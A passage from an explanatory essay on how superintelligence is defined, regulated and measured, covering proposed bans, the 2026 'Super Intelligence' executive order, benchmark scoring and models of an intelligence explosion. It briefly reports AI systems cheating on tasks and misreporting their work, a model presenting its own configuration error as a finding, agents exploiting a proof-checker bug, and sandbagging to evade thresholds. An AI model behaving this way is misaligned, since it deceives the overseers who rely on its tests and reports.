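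Enforcement would concentrate power. Governments would track chips, monitor training and question researchers, and an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues reply that a few people in control of a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. Their reply is convincing if superintelligence is close and likely to arrive in very few hands. If it is decades away, or if many developers would reach it together, people would live under the surveillance for much less benefit.

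A long halt would also delay any good a superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases. The draft treaty exempts specialised systems like self-driving cars, but its drafters accept that people would forgo some benefits. Some critics would prefer a short pause in which AI systems do the alignment research. The drafters doubt that early AGIs would be both capable and trustworthy enough to solve alignment. They also want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because by then governments would have to police the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. AI agents already do some of this research, so there may be little time left to stop before that point.

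Supporters disagree about whether a ban should ever end. The Statement and the draft treaty both allow for superintelligence eventually. The treaty's suggested conditions include years of success in alignment research and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Sanders and Casar call their ban permanent, so it would presumably continue even if researchers solved alignment. Continuing the ban at that point would be much harder to defend on safety grounds, although someone who objects mainly to the concentration of power might still support it.

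### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

While some politicians were trying to ban superintelligence, the US government began using the word for technology it wanted to promote. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The White House argued that the old name makes the technology sound like a mere imitation of human thinking. Trump had earlier asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

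The order defines Super Intelligence the way federal law already defines artificial intelligence, as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives people set. An email spam filter meets this definition. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the order changes the government's terminology but not which technologies federal law covers. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

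The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, until 28 November (60 days) to propose a legal definition and any changes to the existing definition of AI. It is unclear whether he met that deadline. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition and mentioned no replacement. Kratsios may have sent the president a draft privately, because the order asked him to submit a proposal but did not ask him to publish it.

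The new usage makes a ban harder to discuss, since a call to "ban superintelligence" could now seem to include ordinary software such as spam filters. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for the most advanced language models, those at or near what he called "the high bar of super intelligence". Even some federal agencies use both terms on the same web page.

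Microsoft also uses the word for something it wants to promote, but it includes limits in the definition. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, as head of Microsoft AI, described a "humanist superintelligence" that would always serve people, concentrate on particular problems such as medical diagnosis, and have restricted autonomy. This describes the company's intentions and is not binding. Most researchers would not call a system that excelled only at medicine a superintelligence, because their definitions require breadth. A system that escaped Suleyman's limits would no longer count as "humanist", so his definition is not evidence that the limits would work.

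### What a regulator could observe

A regulator using a performance definition could test a system and compare its scores with people's. Under Sanders and Casar's wording, officials would first have to decide how many tasks make a "broad range". They could test the system only after a developer had trained it, and by then the developer might already have broken the law. A developer wanting to stay below the threshold would also have a reason to make its system perform badly on the tests.

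Danger is harder to observe than performance, because nobody can safely test whether an AI could overthrow a government. Officials could test for related abilities, such as breaking into computers, deceiving evaluators or avoiding shutdown, but they would still have to judge whether an AI with those abilities could overthrow a government. Whether an AI is dangerous also depends on conditions outside the laboratory. An AI that could disable a country's power grid this year might fail next year if engineers had repaired the grid's security flaws, even if the AI had not changed. However, a definition based on danger would cover a system that could seize power despite being bad at many ordinary tasks, which a strict definition based on performance would miss.

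Computing power is the easiest of these things to measure. Inspectors can count chips, check electricity use and require a developer to declare a training run before it starts. But it is only a rough guide to ability, and it becomes less reliable each year as algorithms improve. The treaty sets a low limit for this reason, which would stop many harmless models along with any dangerous ones.

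## Where the threshold lies between human and superhuman ability

Testing whether a machine "exceeds human intelligence" requires choosing which people to compare it with, which tasks to set, what tools and how much time to allow, and how to combine the results. Most definitions settle one or two of these choices and leave the others open. The open choices matter a great deal for today's systems, which are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, though they would hardly matter for a machine that was slightly better at everything.

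### Which people, at which tasks

The human standard can be anything from a typical adult to a whole organisation. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult and rules out combining the knowledge and skills of all such adults. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether an AI is as good as most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, compares an AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same job.

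"The best human" is ambiguous. The best mathematician and the best novelist are different people, so a machine that has to beat the best human in every field is held to a standard no single person has ever met. A machine that only equalled a competent expert in every field would be worse than the top specialist in each, but it would have a wider range than any person. Genewein and colleagues think such a machine would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and what they call ASI.

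The choice of tasks can by itself determine whether a system passes the threshold. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish definitions that cover all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks people can do, and all important tasks people can do. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure only mental ability. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its generality score, so a system with perfect reasoning but no ability to sense or move would get 50 per cent.

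Commercial testers make similar choices. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. They deliberately leave out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for tracking the best models, but a top score would be poor evidence that a system outperforms people at most kinds of work.

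The mix of tasks also affects which AI looks strongest. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### Time, tools and people who use AI

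A test score means little without the time taken to achieve it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. A fair comparison with people would have to give them a time limit too, and it is not obvious how to set one, because a thousand copies of a model running for an hour could be counted as one hour of elapsed time or a thousand hours of work.

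Tools make the threshold harder to place, because the people being compared with machines now use AI themselves. Suppose a translator can handle 3,000 words a day alone and 12,000 with an AI assistant, and a new machine can translate 10,000 to the same standard without help. The machine is faster than the translator working alone, which is the relevant comparison for someone asking whether machines have overtaken the human brain. An employer deciding whether to keep the translator needs to compare the machine with the translator using the assistant, who is still faster.

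If people may use the machine being tested, they can submit its answers unchanged, so the comparison cannot show that the machine outperforms them. The 2010 cut-off in Genewein and colleagues' definition rules this out.

Testing people without AI is simpler than testing them with it, but neither gives a fixed standard. Programmers who rely on AI for years may get worse at working without it, so a machine could cross the threshold without improving. Experienced professionals who still work unaided will also become harder to find.

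This affects Altman and Brockman's November 2026 proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If "people" includes those who use the latest AI, each new model raises the limit for the next one. Such a limit would need a date, as the DeepMind definition has.

### Combining uneven scores

Suppose that a system scores three times as high as the best human in nine domains and half as high in the tenth. There are at least three simple ways to judge it:

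| Rule | Calculation | Result | Is it superhuman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (9 × 3 + 0.5) ÷ 10 | 2.75 | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Minimum | lowest of the ten scores | 0.5 | No |
| Coverage | share of domains above 1 | 90% | Yes for "most" domains, no for "all" |

Each of these rules has some merit. The minimum is the best guide to whether the system could, without help, do a job that needs all ten abilities, but it is a bad guide to what the system could do with a human colleague who takes over the tenth domain.

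The average only works with scores for which "three times as good" means something. If the best human gets 90 per cent of exam questions right and a machine gets 99 per cent, the machine is 1.1 times as good by correct answers and ten times as good by errors. Coverage and the minimum avoid most of this problem when they are used only to check whether a score is above or below the human one. But coverage depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. If the tester split the weak domain into six, and the system fell short in all of them, coverage would drop from 90 to 60 per cent even though the system had not changed.

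Hendrycks and colleagues made one of the most detailed attempts to turn such a profile into a single number. They started from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how people's results in different mental tests vary together. Their framework has ten domains, each worth 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

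| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

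GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, at the level of an educated adult, but none for storing new long-term memories, which in a person would be severe amnesia.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up the scores lets strong domains hide a complete failure in another. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

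Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the *n* domains. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. Its limit as *p* approaches 0 is the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores), and its limit as *p* approaches minus infinity is the lowest score. In Fourati's version, GPT-5 scores 58 per cent at *p* = 1, 50 per cent at 0.5, 16 per cent at 0 and zero at −1. Averaged over the whole range from −1 to 1, it scores 24 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-4.

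Some of these figures are fragile. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were ten times as large, GPT-5 would score about 20 per cent instead of 16. He also considers an imaginary successor that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 per cent instead of zero for storing memories. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise to about 54 per cent. Because one weakness affects the geometric mean so strongly, it is more useful for finding weaknesses than for measuring how far AI has come.

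Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24 per cent is closer to the roughly 10 to 18 per cent that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test. This is weak evidence, since a test's designers can make it as hard as they like. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series, but this does not mean that the model is 99.9 per cent general.

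The two sides disagree more about how to measure progress towards AGI than about where AGI begins. Each of the ten domains in the original framework contributes at most 10 per cent, so a system reaches 100 per cent only with full marks in all of them, and all of Fourati's averages then give 100 per cent too. Scores for superintelligence, however, have no natural ceiling. The imaginary system in the first table would score 95 per cent if the tester capped each domain at human level, and 275 per cent without the cap.

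The models of late 2026 seem to have no published scores on the ten-domain framework. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the framework's website in August, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 scores in November. The figure of 57 per cent dates from 2025, so it does not reliably indicate how close current systems are to AGI.

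### What the systems of late 2026 can do

The strongest evidence of superhuman ability comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. On this one problem, the result arguably passes even the DeepMind comparison with a research field, although tens of thousands of experts never worked on the hypothesis full-time.

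However, the AI had help from Alpöge, who guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, since computers can check the answers. Outside mathematics, Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The results are different for everyday professional work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. In the October round, six models attempted eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards they use for employees and scored each piece of work by the share of requirements it met. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.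 The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

A careful researcher would have caught some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, but still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a simple one.

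In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

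These results depend heavily on how the scores are combined. Fable 5.2 met about 82 per cent of the requirements on average, but its coverage was zero because it completed no task to the full standard. Coverage matters to employers because someone has to find and fix the remaining faults. But a system that was hopeless at the job would probably not meet 82 per cent of the requirements.

The zero also partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, models will keep failing most of the remaining tasks, however much they improve. The tasks also come from a single organisation with its own style, and a skilled newcomer might fail some of them on the first day.

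Software engineering lies somewhere in between. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes to software on whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in Anthropic's comparison when it released the model. Maintainers also reject plenty of changes that people write, so this score can't be compared with human ability without knowing how human programmers do on the same tasks.

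Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index count a project as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best rate of 15.8 per cent, by Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5 per cent when the index first appeared. Many of the projects involve visual work such as architecture and animation, so the index probably understates what AI can do with text and code.

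Mollick's experiments help explain how one system can look both so good and so limited. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works, with annotations from Auden's writing. Mollick thinks the website would have taken people months to make. He found no major factual errors, but the first version was dull and the second was childish. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it never identified one by itself. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI. He chose the tasks and judged the results himself, so this is more an informed opinion than a measurement.

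### Which definitions the current systems meet

Applied to this evidence, the main definitions give the following verdicts:

| Definition | Met in late 2026? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No | People still do better at many intellectual tasks |
| Bostrom's 1998 definition | No | AI far surpasses the best minds in too few fields |
| Legg and Hutter's score | No verdict | It has no threshold, and nobody knows the human score |
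| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | No | AI does not outperform all humans across a wide range of tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues' ASI | No | AI may outdo a research field on some problems, but not on virtually all |
| Goldfeder and colleagues' SAI | Probably not | AI still learns some skills poorly from examples, though the definition sets no required speed |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | AI does not outperform all humans at essentially every cognitive task |
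| S. 2938 | Arguable | The answer depends on "most" domains and on what counts as self-modification |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Probably yes | "A broad range" of domains is a low bar |
| Draft treaty | Not shown | Nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity |
| Trump's executive order | Yes | It covers all AI |

The choice of threshold matters most in practice for Sanders and Casar's bill, whose summary does not specify which humans an AI has to match. The best current models are at least as good as an ordinary adult at mathematics, programming, translation, summarising long documents and answering questions about science and law. On a plain reading, the ban would therefore already apply to them. Epoch's results don't change this, because they show only that AI falls short of professionals at their own jobs.

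The sponsors probably didn't intend this. Their bill also provides for a pause on advanced AI and a process for reviewing models, which would have little purpose if the best existing models were already illegal. A company could argue in court that the word "superintelligence" implies a higher standard, or that "human" means a skilled professional. But a person who could face 20 years in prison should not have to wait for a judge to decide what the standard is. Replacing "match or exceed" with "far exceed", naming a comparison class and specifying a minimum share of domains would remove most of the doubt.

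The definition in S. 2938 is harder to apply because it also requires autonomy and a potential for self-modification. AI agents already carry out long software projects, and an agent with access to its own weights and a training program could in principle modify itself. An official could reasonably decide either way. A mistake would matter less with this definition because it does not determine what developers must do.

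### Whether there has to be one threshold

Many researchers doubt that any single point separates human from superhuman ability. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and see no need for a precise boundary, as long as ASI lies well above AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues go further, arguing that if human intelligence is not general, the human level has no special place on a scale of intelligence. Evidence from 2026 partly supports these views. AI passed the best human mathematicians on a famous problem before it could reliably design a chart, so a single date on which it "became superhuman" would not describe its progress well.

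A law may need a boundary even if there is no natural one. A driver's risk does not suddenly change at 70 miles an hour, but a speed limit is still useful because drivers know the limit and the police can measure whether they exceed it. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to set similar thresholds for AI. He scores a system on ten axes, including autonomy, planning, memory and economic output, and combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean that penalises uneven performance. To move up a level, a system must also meet minimum requirements, including measures of how fast it improves itself. This makes the thresholds testable in principle, but Chojecki illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments, and somebody still has to choose the tasks, weights and cut-off points.

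His penalty for uneven abilities would be a mistake in a safety law. A system that could break into any computer network would be dangerous even if it planned badly and had no memory, but a geometric mean would give it a low score for those weaknesses. A regulator concerned with such a system should look at its highest score in a dangerous domain, while an employer who wants to replace a whole job should look at the lowest score among the abilities the job requires. A claim that machines have overtaken humanity in general requires high coverage, with the tasks and the comparison class fixed in advance.

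Several thresholds therefore seem better than one. Legislators could require security measures when a model reaches a certain level at hacking, and outside supervision when it can run long projects unaided, without deciding whether it is superintelligent. However, more thresholds are harder for the public to follow and give companies more ways to evade the rules. A developer could divide dangerous abilities among ten specialised models, none of which reached a threshold alone, and join them in one product. The rules would have to apply to the combined system as well as to each model, and testers would have to repeat their tests whenever a developer added a tool or let the models run for longer.

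## The argument that AI will speed up its own development

How soon AI crosses any of these thresholds depends partly on who does the research. Until recently people did almost all of it. If AI systems took over, each improvement could help produce the next one sooner, a process known as recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good expected this process to end in an intelligence explosion, and his argument can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

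1. Machines can match or surpass people at AI research.
2. Their research yields machines that are better still at AI research.
3. Further improvements do not become hard to find so quickly that the process slows down.
4. Therefore, AI ability rises faster and faster and leaves human ability far behind.

The first premise follows almost directly from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which is already better than people at designing machines. He did not state the third premise. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it need not, because ideas may become harder to find or some scarce input may hold up the process.

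Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for AI capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for an acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. The second definition is more useful here because hardly anyone expects infinite capabilities.

### Whether machines can match AI researchers

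AI research is in some ways an easy job to automate. Researchers do nearly all of it on computers, they can often measure success precisely, and AI companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's. Chan and colleagues therefore think AI may automate this job before most others. One automated system has already written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference. In some settings, AI is also better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misreport what they have done. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can finish in hours or days.

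An AI system that matched one good researcher would matter so much because a company could run a huge number of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas frontier developers employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's models. That could easily be wrong, because developers increasingly get better results by letting a model work for longer.

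If people still had to do a tenth of the work of AI research at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast, however many copies of an AI a company ran. Cunningham and colleagues say AI agents may lack research "taste", the judgement about which ideas deserve an experiment. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate, so it is hard to say whether the first premise will soon be true or only nearly true.

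### Whether their work yields better machines

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI systems could improve their successors. The systems can write better code and designs, including chip designs. They can produce better training data, as AlphaZero did by playing chess and Go against itself until it became superhuman at both. Groups of them can also divide work among specialists, which frees computing power to run more specialists.

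Most of the debate concerns software because its feedback loop is much faster than hardware's. A company can use an improved model to help develop the next one almost immediately, whereas factories may take years to produce a better chip design.

The loop can continue only if AI keeps getting better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could improve at a narrow set of skills, such as raising scores on research benchmarks, without improving at much else. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. The agent could do this within seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly unless the model also improved.

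Each round of improvement also requires a way to tell which of several new systems is best. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could seriously slow progress once AI is beyond human level, because people will no longer be able to check the work quickly enough. They describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although several agents tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Repeated self-improvement could similarly produce systems that are very good at exploiting flaws in the test used to select them.

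The second premise is therefore strongest for improvements that are easy to measure, such as making a model cheaper to run. It is weaker for originality or good judgement, which a developer might need just as much.

### A model of the feedback loop

The third premise depends on quantities, so it needs a model. The usual one adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. The proportional growth rate of AI software is

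growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the software, measured, for instance, by how much work a developer can get from a given number of chips. R is the amount of research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.8 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 43 per cent.

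When people do the research, progress slows unless their number keeps growing. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, research effort has to grow by 74 per cent for every doubling of A to keep the pace constant. Something similar has happened with computer chips. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

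If AI does all the research, effort can grow by itself. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ/β is above 1, every improvement makes the next one come faster, and if it is below 1, every improvement makes the next one come more slowly. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before:

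- With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, λ/β is 1.25 and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last.
- With λ = 1 and β = 1.25, λ/β is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes six months in both cases, software reaches the following levels at these times:

| Software level, compared with the start | λ/β = 1.25 | λ/β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
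| 1,024 times | 2.9 years | 12 years |
| About a million times | 3.6 years | 82 years |
| Infinite | 3.9 years | never |

The difference between the two cases starts small but eventually becomes enormous. The first two doublings take about 11 months in one case and 13 in the other, so an outside observer could hardly tell at first which case they were in.

Even when λ/β is 0.8, software becomes 32 times better in under four years. If that were enough to turn an AGI into a superintelligence, superintelligence could arrive quickly even if the third premise were false.

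### Why growth would not become infinite

In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings fit into 3.9 years because each takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. The times add up to a finite total, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1. Ord describes a simple version that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. By the end of the fourth year, their speed is infinite.

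Ord objects that real improvements come in rounds. If the length of a round, which he calls the generation time, can never fall below some minimum, a developer can complete only a finite number of rounds in any period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total improvement is finite too. Training a frontier model can currently take three months or more. Developers could shorten this, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that they could bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

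A minimum generation time would still allow an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense. If a developer completed only four generations a year but each made its software ten times better, the software would be ten thousand times better by the end of the year. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI took over research and shortened each generation, then settle at a very fast but steady exponential rate once generations could get no shorter, and eventually level off near some limit. The limit might come from the best possible silicon chips, from neural networks themselves or from missing training data. A weakness in the first system could also stall the process much earlier.

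The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical of the assumptions about growth. Genewein and colleagues cite his 2024 work for the point that sustained hyperbolic growth, which heads towards infinity, is a strong assumption. It requires λ/β to stay above 1 throughout, even after researchers have made the easy improvements. Chan and colleagues agree that this ratio must eventually fall below 1.

Even a short explosion could improve software greatly. In the example above, software would become a thousand times better in less than three years even if λ/β dropped below 1 after ten doublings. Thorstad's point is therefore a strong objection to unlimited growth but a much weaker one to a short burst. How large a burst could be depends on how far today's software is from its limits, which nobody knows.

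### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate λ/β from past progress. If software and research effort have both grown steadily, λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concluded that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI did the research. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), estimated that such an explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. Both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent data.

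Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Chan and colleagues report their central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies wholly above 1, but the intervals for the other two fields include values well below 1.

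Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power. Software efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year (as a continuous rate, so that 1.1 means roughly a tripling). Compute grew at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight, since it takes up about that share of research spending. This gives

λ/β = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

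which is just below the threshold. The choice of what to count as research effort can therefore decide whether the model predicts an explosion.

Neither measure is very good. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision, and counting only OpenAI's inputs misses academic research. Chan and colleagues add that past software gains may have depended on growing supplies of chips, in which case the true ratio is lower than it appears. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and including them would raise the ratio.

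As an illustration, Chan and colleagues average the higher estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, software would be improving ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months.

The value of λ is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's model keeps λ at or below 1 to allow for duplicated work. This matters less than it seems, because data on steady growth give a better estimate of the ratio of λ to β than of either number alone. With the same ratio and λ = 1, β would be 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

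These calculations all assume that AI has completely taken over the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI already contributes enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They calculate that this would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and they think the figure has been rising. This evidence suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but could soon become so.

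### Fixed compute and slow experiments

The model above leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but only enough spare chips for a few dozen large experiments, most of the researchers could not test their ideas.

Ho and Whitfill calculate how much this could matter. Suppose extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of chips, for example by planning each experiment more carefully. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, doubling the number of researchers while keeping the chips fixed raises total input by only 26 per cent. λ/β is then a third as large, so the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, and the OpenAI estimate falls to 0.32. None of them still implies an explosion. If extra researchers cannot make up for missing chips at all, progress depends entirely on the supply of chips, whatever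 the value of λ/β.

Better algorithms may not solve this problem, because they reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size but also make frontier models more advanced. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier models, the two effects cancel out. Chan and colleagues accept that the limited data then rule out a software-only explosion.

They reply that experiments may not have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. It might also waste fewer experiments, or find improvements by reasoning alone. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and nobody outside the companies knows how common this is.

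Experiments could help settle the matter. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that succeed in small training runs still succeed in large ones. A test at full scale would need as many chips as a frontier training run, so only a few organisations could run it, and they might prefer to keep the results secret.

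Time limits progress separately from chips. Some discoveries have to come one after another, and a million researchers cannot finish a three-month experiment in an afternoon. The basic model ignores this, so with enough researchers it would predict almost unlimited progress in five minutes. Developers can save time by improving an existing model through post-training instead of starting again, and by using more efficient algorithms to train new ones faster. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

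The compute objection is the strongest objection to Good's third premise, but it assumes that software improves alone, with a fixed stock of chips. Developers keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a wider feedback loop in which AI earns money that pays for more compute, and Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion. That would take longer because it requires building factories and power stations.

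### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with earlier technologies and doubt that its effects will be so abrupt. Genewein and colleagues summarise this possibility as one in which AI has profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and society has time to adapt.

Slow institutions are one reason to take this view seriously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example, although it predicts extremely rapid change. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a key American meeting on authorising the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. A faster way to design vaccines would not have shortened that delay. Chan and colleagues also concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology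 much, because companies would still need to run physical experiments, set up supply chains and comply with regulations.

AI companies have far fewer such obstacles in their own research. They can use a new model internally before releasing it, so an intelligence explosion could begin inside a laboratory while hospitals and government offices were still using older software. Slow adoption elsewhere would not directly prevent this, but it could do so indirectly if research needed ever more chips and the company had to pay for them by selling AI to those hospitals and offices. The normal-technology view is therefore a much better argument against an intelligence explosion if compute is the bottleneck.

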